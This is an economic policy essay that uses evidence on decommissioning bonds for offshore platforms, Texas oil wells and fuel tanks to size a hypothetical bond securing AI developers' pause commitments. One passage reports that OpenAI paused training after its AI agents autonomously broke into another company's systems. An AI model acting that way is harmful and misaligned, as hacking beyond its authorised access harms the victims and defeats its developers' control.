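An operator normally has one year after a lease ends to plug its wells and remove its platforms. On active leases, BSEE's guidance generally allows eight years after last use for wells and ten for platforms. GAO's June 2023 count of overdue facilities in the Gulf breaks down as follows:

| | Wells | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| On leases that had ended | 1,708 | 383 |
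| Idle on active leases | 1,041 | 124 |
| Total | 2,749 | 507 |

More than three-quarters of the offshore infrastructure due for decommissioning was past its deadline. Operators had not even temporarily plugged about 1,300 of the overdue wells, and more than 800 of the idle wells had produced nothing for over ten years.

A missed decommissioning deadline is a warning of possible default, but many companies that miss one eventually finish the work. On leases that ended between 2010 and 2022, operators missed the one-year deadline for 44 percent of wells and 56 percent of platforms. By June 2023, they had decommissioned more than half of those late wells and about 70 percent of the late platforms.

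On leases that had ended, BSEE had issued citations or orders for about 94 percent of the overdue wells and 96 percent of the overdue platforms, but it had open referrals for fines on only 32 wells and six platforms, less than 2 percent of each. BSEE officials told GAO that citations and orders are essentially warnings and are unlikely to make a company act if it is unwilling or unable to pay.

BSEE can also order an operator to suspend production or refer it to BOEM for disqualification. It had never ordered a suspension specifically over late decommissioning, and it had made only one referral even partly for that reason. Neither agency had clear criteria for when to disqualify a company. A disqualified operator could requalify under the same name or a new one, because BOEM required little more than a legal entity in the United States and a registration number.

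Some deadlines are hard to enforce. Deadlines for idle equipment appear only in guidance, so BSEE must issue an order before it can cite a company for disobeying. Off California, BSEE considers the one-year deadline unrealistic because the platforms are very large and the region lacks the equipment to remove them. Eight platforms there were past the deadline in 2023, and no company had ever removed one.

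Poor records make enforcement even harder. BSEE's systems don't readily show who the former owners are or how to contact them. The Inspector General's audit found one bankruptcy in which Interior had filed six claims worth more than $8 billion. The agencies' tracking list included only one of the six companies and no amounts, and the agencies later removed that company without recording the outcome.

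### The fear of causing a bankruptcy

BSEE officials told GAO that they are reluctant to fine operators that miss deadlines because a fine could push a weak company into bankruptcy. If no other company is liable, the government could then be responsible for the clean-up. BSEE is reluctant to suspend production for the same reason. Fines also take years to collect, and the money goes to the Treasury rather than to clean-up.

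BOEM faces a similar problem when it demands security. The Opportune study argued that larger bonding requirements would cause bankruptcies, partly because sureties had threatened to leave the offshore market. Such bankruptcies are plausible for some weak companies. But a company that cannot afford a bond may be unable to afford the clean-up either, and delaying the requirement helps only if the company uses the extra time to save.

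Suppose a company earns $12 million a year, has five years of production left and will then owe $50 million for clean-up. Demanding the $50 million in cash immediately would probably bankrupt it. If BOEM requires nothing, the company could pay all $60 million it earns to lenders and shareholders. If it instead pays $10 million a year into a trust, the full $50 million will be there when production ends. Even if the company fails after two years, the public will have $20 million. The hard part is starting early enough, because a company with one year left could save only $12 million.

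Interior's 2026 proposal includes another way to avoid diverting cash from decommissioning work. A company that will finish decommissioning within a year could give BOEM a signed contract or schedule, with evidence of funding, instead of new security. If it missed the deadline, it would have ten days after BOEM's notice to meet the original demand. This makes sense for a solvent company that has already booked a contractor, but it is riskier when a company misses the deadline because it ran out of money, since ten days won't help it find a surety.

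The environmental groups proposed barring companies with overdue clean-up from acquiring or transferring leases, a penalty that takes no cash from the operator. They reviewed BOEM's records and found that the agency had never returned a transfer application because the buyer or seller had broken the decommissioning rules. Blocking purchases seems sensible, because it stops a company from taking on more clean-up before it has finished what it already owes. But a ban on all sales could hinder clean-up if a financially stronger company wants to buy the lease and do the work.

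Interior agreed with all four of GAO's 2024 recommendations, which included stronger enforcement and more supplemental bonding. It said it had set clearer deadlines for idle equipment, was improving its records, and planned a new decommissioning rule and a "fitness-to-operate" standard for companies. In 2026, it added that old equipment isn't necessarily a sign of financial risk. This is a fair point about old platforms with solvent owners, but BOEM and BSEE officials told GAO that late clean-up and poor maintenance can signal financial stress.

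Progress on the recommendations has been uneven. GAO reported in April 2024 that Interior had finalised its bonding rule but hadn't yet proposed the new decommissioning rule. GAO had made more than 100 recommendations on federal oil and gas over 11 years, and about a third were still open in March 2025, according to its *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025). Interior's 2026 proposal to cut the required security would do the opposite of what GAO recommended.

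An agency may later undo the changes it made in response to a GAO recommendation. GAO marked all seven of its 2015 recommendations as implemented after Interior acted on them, partly because BOEM had issued the stricter 2016 guidance. BOEM later withdrew that guidance.

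## Evidence that bonding rules change operators' behaviour

A bond can pay for clean-up even if the operator behaves as before. Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies suggests it should also change behaviour. A surety that can tell careful operators from careless ones will charge the careless ones more, which gives them a reason to improve. If the surety can't tell them apart, the premium works like a tax, driving out companies that were profitable only because they never expected to pay for clean-up. The best tests of this come from onshore oil wells, factories and fuel tanks, where economists can compare large numbers of sites.

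### The Texas bonding rule

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the most detailed test, follows Texas oil and gas producers before and after the state made them all post bonds. Texas first required bonds in 1991, but a producer with a clean record could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" each year instead, and most did. A law passed in June 2001 ended that option.

The bonds were small, according to an earlier version of the study in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). A producer had to post $2 per foot of well depth, or about $6,600 for an average well. It could instead cover up to 10 wells with a $25,000 bond, 11 to 99 wells with a $50,000 bond, or 100 or more wells with a $250,000 bond. Sureties usually charged 1 to 2.5 percent a year but could ask for 15 percent or more from a producer that looked risky. A $25,000 bond would cost a safe producer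 about $500 a year and a risky one $3,750. The higher price could be a serious expense for the fifth of Texas producers with annual revenue below about $27,000.

Texas producers renew their operating licences every year, in a month that depends on when they first registered. Each had to comply with the bonding rule at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards, so a company with a March renewal needed a bond 11 months before one with a February renewal. Companies couldn't choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* finds no systematic difference in size between those that renewed in different months. Researchers can therefore compare companies that renewed just before and just after the rule began, and compare bonded and unbonded companies in the same month, when both faced the same oil price.

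### Which companies left

About 16 percent of producers left the industry during the rollout year, when about 11 percent would otherwise have been expected to leave. The increase was concentrated among small companies, as these exit rates from Boomhower show (each year runs from March to February):

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rollout) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
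| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low rates in 2003 might mean the rule only made some companies leave a little early. But the rate also fell among the largest producers, which the rule had barely affected, so something else, such as the oil price, probably explains part of the drop.

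The companies that left had worse records. For 22 percent of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with 9.5 percent of those that stayed. The companies that left also had about 40 percent more water-protection violations per well, though one of Boomhower's two estimates of this difference is too imprecise to rule out chance.

About 88 percent of the leases held by departing companies passed to other operators, and most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Licence renewals in other years had no clear effect on output, so the paperwork is unlikely to have caused the drop.

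### Orphaned wells, violations and blowouts

Environmental results improved too. Boomhower estimates these changes:

| Outcome | All producers | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned wells per lease, among companies that left | −65% | −76% |
| Water-protection violations | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | No separate estimate |

Departing companies had been orphaning about 16 wells a month in total, and this fell to about three. Boomhower very roughly values the harm from an orphaned well at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. At that value, orphaning 13 fewer wells a month would prevent about $19 million in harm a year.

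These estimates are less secure than the ones for exits because they compare the years before and after the rule, and something else could have changed in between. Boomhower checked for other new Texas regulations and found none that seemed likely to matter. He also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. The share of departing companies that orphaned wells in Texas fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to Louisiana, almost the same as the 4.7 points he found from Texas data alone.

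The figures for orphaned wells could also overstate the improvement if the rule pushed companies to walk away from their wells during the rollout, because those companies left without bonds and count as part of the "before" period. However, small companies that left in the rollout year orphaned about 0.092 wells per lease, close to the 0.086 for the five years before March 2003. After that, the rate fell to roughly 0.03. The rule may still have caused some extra orphaned wells at first, because more companies left that year. Offshore regulators therefore have reason to fear that demanding security could cause the default it is meant to cover, but in Texas the later drop in orphaned wells was much larger than any initial increase.

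Violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This result is fairly convincing because both groups faced the same inspectors and oil prices. Much of the improvement seems to have come from companies changing their conduct. In the 2015 version of the study, violations per well fell by 19 percent overall and by 16 percent among companies that stayed in business throughout, although these estimates were imprecise.

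The drop in blowouts is harder to attribute to the bonds. It began when the law passed, about nine months before the law required anyone to have a bond. Producers may have become more careful early to get a cheaper bond, but a bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a bond worth a few thousand dollars per well adds little to the incentive to prevent one. The state's database also had only 533 blowouts from 1990 to early 2014, about 22 a year, so a few accidents could change the rate considerably. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated drop from 69 percent to 51 percent.

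### What happened when parent companies became less liable

If making companies responsible for clean-up improves their conduct, reducing that responsibility should make it worse. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested this using the 1998 US Supreme Court decision *United States v. Bestfoods*. The Court ruled that a parent company is not liable for the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's polluted site just because it helps run the subsidiary. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, the parent is liable only if it manages or directs the operations that involve pollution, or if a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies.

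Before *Bestfoods*, some federal appeals courts had held parent companies liable more readily than others, so the decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed at the two groups of plants. For example, if emissions had risen by 2 percent where the law stayed the same and by 9 percent where parents gained protection, they would have attributed the difference of 7 percentage points to the decision.

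They found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. Production didn't change, but the companies invested less in reducing pollution. In a conference response titled *Discussion*, Sussman (2019) wrote that the increase was in emissions to the ground and that production-related measures to reduce pollution fell by 15 to 17 percent.

The effect came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, according to Akey and Appel's presentation of the paper. This fits Shavell's model, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has reason to be careful whether or not its parent is liable too. The study is also the best available evidence that a parent guarantee can make the parent invest more in preventing harm. But a guarantee of a stated sum may have a smaller effect, because it exposes the parent to smaller losses than open-ended liability does.

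### Pricing the risk of leaking fuel tanks

Fuel tanks under petrol stations corrode and can leak into groundwater. More than 30 US states have run public funds that help pay for the clean-up, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. These funds have rarely based their fees on risk, so an owner with an old steel tank could pay as much as one with a new tank.

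Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied 14 years of tank leaks at individual sites, during which one state closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance. The change cut leaks by more than 20 percent. They estimate that it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million. Insurers charged more for risky tanks, so owners closed or replaced them before they leaked.

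This study separates the effect of charging risky owners more from the effect of having clean-up money available, while the Texas study combines them. Clean-up money was available under both systems, so the improvement came from charging risky owners more. This also counts against a flat-rate levy like Australia's. The main weakness is that only one state made the switch, so other changes there at the same time could explain some of the result.

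### Why Texas still has orphaned wells

The Texas rule discouraged companies from orphaning wells, but the bonds cover little of the clean-up cost when companies do it anyway. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a working paper covering about 2,150 well sites in six states, found an average clean-up cost of $67,000. That is about ten times the $6,600 bond for an average Texas well in 2002. A company that used a $50,000 bond to cover 99 wells had about $500 of security for each. Cowan, an energy finance analyst, reports that taxpayers are increasingly paying for orphaned wells in Texas.

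The bonds that the federal government requires for onshore wells have been even smaller. They averaged $2,122 per well in 2019, against estimated clean-up costs of $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. The government later raised the minimum amounts but now proposes to return the minimum for a single lease to its 1960 level of $10,000.

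Companies can also avoid cleaning up a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), found that US wells are often sold, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Lower running costs may explain some of these sales, as they may offshore. But the pattern is the reverse of what happened in Texas in 2002, when the bonding rule moved wells from small companies to larger ones. Requiring an adequate bond before each sale, as BOEM can offshore, would probably have a similar effect to the Texas rule.

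### Three limits of bonds

Economists wrote about the weaknesses of environmental bonds long before these studies measured their effects. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) argued in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* that some operators don't have the cash for a bond, that a regulator may be tempted to seize or keep one unfairly, and that a contract may be too vague to enforce. They took their argument from labour economics, where an employer might ask workers to put up money that they lose if they shirk. The later journal version is *The Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Herriges, Shogren and Govindasamy, 1993).

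Lack of cash was a real problem in Texas. Bonding raised the exit rate among producers by about 5 percentage points, and a local newspaper had warned that it could close thousands of family businesses. More producers would probably have left if they had needed to deposit the money themselves, but 97 percent of those with bonds used a surety or a bank. Boomhower doubts that the rule shut out many responsible companies, because the bonds were small and most premiums were low. Those reasons become weaker as bonds approach the full cost of clean-up and sureties start asking for collateral, as W&T Offshore's did.

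None of the studies measures how often regulators seize bonds unfairly. Regulators probably have little temptation to do so in decommissioning, because they have to spend the money on plugging the well and gain nothing if the operator was about to plug it anyway. The temptation would be stronger if they could keep the money for their own budgets. A surety can also contest an unfair claim.

Vague terms matter less for plugging wells than for many other obligations, since an inspector can check whether a well has a cement plug. The Texas bonds also required producers to prevent pollution of any ground or surface water, which is harder to judge. Orphaned wells fell by 65 percent and water-protection violations by only 25 percent, as one would expect if bonds work best for clear duties. But there are other explanations. For example, a surety loses money directly when a company abandons a well,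 while many violations never lead to a claim.

### Large companies and one-off decisions

The largest fifth of Texas producers didn't leave or reduce output in response to the rule, and any fall in their orphaned wells was too small to distinguish from chance. Bonds could still influence large companies if they were large enough, but no company in the study faced a bond that was both large in dollars and large relative to its own wealth. The biggest producer in the data had average revenue of about $2.3 billion a year, and a $250,000 bond at 2 percent would have cost it $5,000.

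The studies therefore provide the strongest evidence about small operators with moderate, measurable costs. Sureties could look at thousands of similar companies, estimate what a well would cost to plug, and reject companies likely to default or charge them more. They would have no such record for predicting whether a leading AI developer would keep a pause commitment. The Texas percentages also describe a whole industry, so a 65 percent drop in orphaned wells doesn't mean that a bond would make one developer 65 percent less likely to break its promise.

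AI developers would also have different reasons to default. In Texas the rule worked partly by removing companies too financially weak to get an affordable bond, and the result in Akey and Appel's study came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. A credit check wouldn't screen out a rich AI developer that later chose to break its promise.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could make AI developers more careful. A catastrophe could cost more than even a large developer owns, and competition and overconfidence may lead developers to spend too little on safety. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers jointly own. This is a plausible way to reduce accidents, because an insurer can inspect a developer's precautions and charge less for good ones.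 But the main deterrent to deliberately breaching a pause commitment would have to be the amount the developer itself could lose.

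## What an AI pause bond would secure and how large it must be

A bond has to secure a promise. The leading AI developers have published policies on when they would slow down or stop, but the promises in them are conditional, and no developer appears to have backed one with money.

### What developers promise about pausing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its original 2023 policy to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

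Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It explains why in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. If one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. The newer promises therefore depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
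|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
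| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

No promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the usual situation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, and a note on its website confirms that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). A bond could not secure a commitment to consider pausing,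 because a company that considers it and decides against it has kept its word.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and its board can change them. The company published five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of them revised the definition of the research threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outside reviewers check each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. More changes are likely, since the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

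OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company also paused some training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so a bond tied to the old text might have been out of date within weeks.

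Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Like the other two policies, it is a company document that the company can revise.

### Two recent pauses

Developers sometimes slow down without a bond. OpenAI paused in August, and Anthropic announced a delay on November 30. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). It could extend the delay in January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

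These cases are encouraging, but each company chose when to stop and for how long. A bond would matter if a company had promised to pause but no longer wanted to.

The Anthropic case also shows that a pause can be hard to define. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a halt to general releases, whereas Amodei's passage concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A company could keep either promise while breaking the other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That might be true of an outright lie, but employees could honestly disagree about whether a particular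 training run counted.

Amodei has proposed a waiting period that would be easier to secure. Nolan reported that a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much more powerful", but the length of the wait is clear and an auditor could check the dates.

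Amodei would probably not offer a bond for a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's leaders also favour limits that apply to more than one company, and proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay.

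### Proposals for escrow, risk bonds and shared liability

No published proposal appears to model an AI pause bond on decommissioning finance. The closest ideas come from international relations and insurance.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their most speculative options include escrow, in which an outside party holds assets that the owner loses if it breaks its promise. Escrow is an example of what they call "tying hands", because the owner bears the cost only if it breaks the promise.

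Patell and Guest identify two problems that would also affect a company's bond. First, if AI causes enormous economic growth, a sum that looks huge when a government stakes it could be trivial by the time the government is tempted to break its word. Second, the people in charge can change, or change their minds, so a sincere promise today is little evidence of what their successors will want. In a company, a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could have the same effect.

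The stake must therefore be large enough to restrain a decision-maker who badly wants to break the promise. Otherwise, as Patell and Guest point out, an aggressive government could act restrained until it had the advantage and then give up the stake. Enforcement should be easier against a company than against a superpower, since a court can order a trustee to hand over a company's money. But it would be harder if the government wanted the company to keep developing AI, for example to stay ahead of China.

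Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into an outside account, and the sponsor pays them a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which the sponsor uses to cover losses. Insurers use these bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and an AI risk bond could cover disasters caused by a developer's models.

Such a bond could still make a developer more careful. If investors demand 8 percent a year on a $500 million bond from a careless developer and 5 percent from a careful one, the careful developer saves $15 million a year. But a developer that broke a promise to pause would lose nothing unless a disaster followed or investors charged more for its next bond. After a disaster, the investors would lose the $500 million, not the developer.

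Under shared residual liability, all developers would contribute when one of them caused more harm than it could pay for. US law has a similar rule for nuclear accidents, under which every reactor owner contributes up to a fixed limit if the damage exceeds the insurance on the reactor. Suppose an AI developer causes $100 billion of harm and can pay only $30 billion. Four other developers splitting the rest equally would each owe $17.5 billion, so they would have good reason to object if they saw it skip a pause. The jointly owned insurer that Trout proposed would create a similar incentive.

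| Arrangement | When money changes hands | Who loses it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow for a promise | The owner breaks the promise | The owner | Secures a promise |
| Catastrophe bond | A defined disaster happens | Investors | Compensates for harm |
| Shared residual liability | Harm exceeds what the responsible company can pay | The other developers | Compensates for harm |
| AI pause bond | The developer breaks its pause commitment | The developer or its guarantor | Secures a promise |

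Compensation is valuable, and a pause bond would not replace it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave companies' ordinary liability for harm intact. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees but thinks liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. Shavell's cap on losses is one reason. A pause bond avoids part of this problem because the developer can lose its stake before any harm occurs, even if none ever does.

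### Why a regulator can't buy a pause

If an offshore operator abandons a well without plugging it, the regulator can use the operator's bond to hire another company to do the work, so plugging the well no longer depends on the operator's motives.

A regulator cannot hire another company to pause on a developer's behalf. Suppose a developer promises not to train a larger model for a year but starts training one before the year ends. The regulator could collect a $25 billion bond and pay every other developer to stop, but the first developer's model would still exist. A court might order the company to stop training and delete the model. That could undo some of the damage if nobody had copied the model or used it to build others, but it would not require the bond money.

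A pause bond must therefore deter the developer from breaching the pause. The money could also help the developer bear the cost of pausing.

A decommissioning bond that covers half the cost can still pay to plug half the wells. But if a pause bond is half the size it needs to be, a developer that only compares gains and losses will break its promise, and none of the pause will take place. A small bond can still help when the gain from a breach is uncertain. If that gain is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $40 billion, an expected penalty of $10 billion would deter a breach in a quarter of cases.

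To estimate the right bond for an offshore platform, BSEE can look up what companies have paid to remove similar ones. For a pause bond, a regulator would have to estimate what the developer would gain by continuing instead of pausing, which the developer knows best and has a reason to understate.

### The size condition

Let C be what the developer loses by pausing instead of carrying on. This includes delayed sales and the value of any lead that it gives up to competitors. Let B be the amount at stake, and let p be the probability that the developer forfeits it after a breach. A developer that is neutral towards risk compares two losses:

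- if it pauses, C
- if it breaks its promise, pB on average

It keeps the promise only if

pB ≥ C,

so the bond must be at least

B = C / p.

Take a purely hypothetical case in which a one-year pause would cost a developer $20 billion, and a breach would lead to forfeiture 80 percent of the time. The bond must be at least

$20 billion / 0.8 = $25 billion.

A $20 billion bond would not be enough, because the developer would expect to lose only $16 billion by breaking its promise.

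C should be the cost of pausing minus anything else the developer would lose by breaking its promise. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's employees joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. A company like that could lose staff if it broke a promise. If the developer in the example expected to lose $5 billion in this way, C would be $15 billion and the bond could be $18.75 billion. But relying on such losses would be risky, because a company might find a popular reason for breaking its promise, such as a competitor's new model.

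A shorter pause requires a smaller bond. If the cost is proportional to the pause's length, a 14-day pause would cost the same developer about $770 million and require a bond of about $960 million, and a 90-day pause would require a bond of about $6.2 billion. The cost may not be proportional, because a two-week pause might not affect a developer's competitive position, while a long one could make it lose its lead.

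### A larger prize or a doubtful trigger

The required bond, in billions of dollars, rises quickly if the cost of pausing increases or forfeiture becomes less certain:

| Cost of pausing | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 6.25 | 10 | 25 |
| $20 billion | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| $100 billion | 125 | 200 | 500 |
| $220 billion | 275 | 440 | 1,100 |

The last row could describe a race for a dominant position. Suppose that breaking the promise would raise a developer's chance of winning a $2 trillion prize by 10 percentage points. That adds an expected $200 billion to the original $20 billion, so the bond must be 11 times as large, whereas the cost of removing an oil platform doesn't usually rise with its owner's prospects.

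A bond posted in the company's own shares would gain value if a breach made the company more valuable, but it might have to be very large. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a breach would raise its value to $1.2 trillion. With p at 0.8, the owners would have to pledge about 21 percent of the company to cancel out the $200 billion gain. If the breach would double the company's value, they would have to pledge 62.5 percent.

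The developer forfeits the bond only if a judge finds that the condition for pausing has been met, somebody discovers that the developer has carried on, and somebody collects the money. If the chances of these steps are 90, 95 and 95 percent, the probability of forfeiture, p, is about 0.81. If the condition is vague and the chance of the first step is only 50 percent, p falls to 0.45, and the bond needed for a pause that costs $20 billion rises from about $25 billion to $44 billion. Under Anthropic's present policy, the judge might have to decide whether the company still believed that it had a significant lead, which could make p very low.

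Inspectors can make a violation more likely to be discovered. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are based at the company and have access similar to employees'. They could probably notice a large secret training run, but their access would be less help in settling a dispute over whether the condition for pausing had been met.

A vague condition can also cause a developer that keeps its promise to lose its bond. This is a version of the unfair seizure that Shogren and colleagues warned about. If that happens with probability f, the developer expects to lose C + fB by pausing and pB by carrying on, so the bond must be at least

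B = C / (p − f).

If a pause costs the developer $20 billion, the bond must be $28.6 billion when p is 0.8 and f is 0.1. When p is 0.45 and f is 0.2, the bond must be $80 billion. Few companies would volunteer for the larger bond, because a developer that pauses as promised still has an expected loss of $16 billion from the judge's mistakes. If the judge is as likely to take the bond from a developer that complies as from one that doesn't, no bond is large enough to deter a breach.

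A clear condition is therefore more valuable than a large bond, because clarity both raises p and lowers f. Increasing the bond also makes wrongful forfeiture more expensive.

### Helping a developer afford the pause

The cost of pausing is much lower if competitors pause too. Suppose $15 billion of the $20 billion cost comes from rivals catching up and $5 billion from delayed sales. If every serious rival also stopped, the developer would need a bond of only $6.25 billion. This fits Anthropic's argument for promises that depend on competitors' behaviour. But the rivals would have to include Chinese developers, since Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A one-year pause by US companies alone could eliminate that lead.

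An outside fund could also pay a developer for each month that it paused. If the payments came to S over the whole pause, the bond could shrink to

(C − S) / p.

With $8 billion of outside support, the developer in the example would need to stake $15 billion instead of $25 billion. Governments or other developers might contribute if they valued the pause enough. But the fund could pay for delays that would have happened anyway, such as Anthropic's six weeks. A developer could also threaten to speed up to get a larger payment.

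Using the developer's own stake for this purpose doesn't work as well. If a trustee released $8 billion of a $25 billion bond on the first day of the pause, only $17 billion would still be at risk. The expected penalty would fall to $13.6 billion, below the $20 billion cost of continuing to pause, so the developer might take the $8 billion and restart training. To keep $25 billion at stake after the release, the developer would have to post $33 billion at the outset.

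The trustee could safely release part of the stake as the pause goes on. If the rest of the pause would cost the developer $10 billion halfway through the year, a stake of $12.5 billion would be enough, and the trustee could return the other $12.5 billion. A decommissioning trust, by contrast, makes its largest payments when the most expensive work begins.

Either kind of support would matter most to a company that has debts and rents its data centres, because it could run short of cash during a long pause.

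### What a $25 billion bond could deter

The trust funds for all US reactors, operating and closed, hold about $95.5 billion. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The hypothetical $25 billion bond is about a quarter of the nuclear trusts' total but only 1.4 percent of Anthropic's valuation.

Anthropic could not sell 1.4 percent of itself without affecting its share price, but investors had just bought about $81 billion of its shares, so raising $25 billion looks feasible. Tying up the money would cost another $2 billion a year if it earned 4 percent in safe investments and the company could have earned 12 percent by using it. Over ten years of waiting for the condition to be met, that would add up to $20 billion, as much as the pause itself would cost.

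A smaller developer might be unable to post $25 billion. A company worth $15 billion would be as judgment-proof as a weak oil producer, and it might gain the most from ignoring a pause that its larger rivals observed.

The richest developers' high valuations also make the bond a weak deterrent for them. With p at 0.8, a $25 billion bond carries an expected penalty of $20 billion, or about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's value after its first trading day. If its leaders thought that breaking a promise would make the company even 2 percent more valuable, the gain would exceed the expected penalty. A bond as large as all the US nuclear trusts combined would deter them only if they expected to gain less than about 4.4 percent.

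Investors' reaction to Anthropic's November announcement suggests that a short pause might cost much less than these examples assume. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. If the company's valuation was still close to its first-day level, that rise added more than $100 billion, which exceeds the total in the nuclear trusts. If the announcement caused the rise, investors thought the delay was good for the company, and no bond would have been necessary.

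The cause is uncertain. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption, and these may have led some investors to buy shares. Amodei's essay also contained proposals for regulation and news about staff moving to safety work. The market's reaction to a voluntary six-week delay is weak evidence of how it would react to a year-long stop with a competitor about to overtake. But the size of the movement shows how hard it would be to set the bond accurately, since the company's market value changed in one morning by several times the $20 billion cost in the example.

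## Applying trust, guarantee, asset-test and former-owner rules to a pause bond

Even a bond of the right size needs someone to hold it, keep its amount up to date and decide when the developer has forfeited it. Decommissioning regulators have worked on these problems for decades, but nobody appears to have applied their solutions to an AI pause. The nuclear and offshore rules and the outside reviews of AI companies described below are real, but the pause-bond terms and the sums in the examples are hypothetical. Most examples use the developer from the previous section. A one-year pause would cost it $20 billion and a breach would have an 80 percent chance of leading to forfeiture, so it has to stake $25 billion.

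### A trust that pays the bills during a pause

The NRC keeps a decommissioning fund outside the reactor owner's control and can object to most non-routine payments before the trustee makes them. Both rules would suit a pause bond with little change. A developer that could withdraw its stake a week before breaking its promise wouldn't be risking anything. Developers also shouldn't be able to borrow against the stake, because their lenders would then have a claim on the same money.

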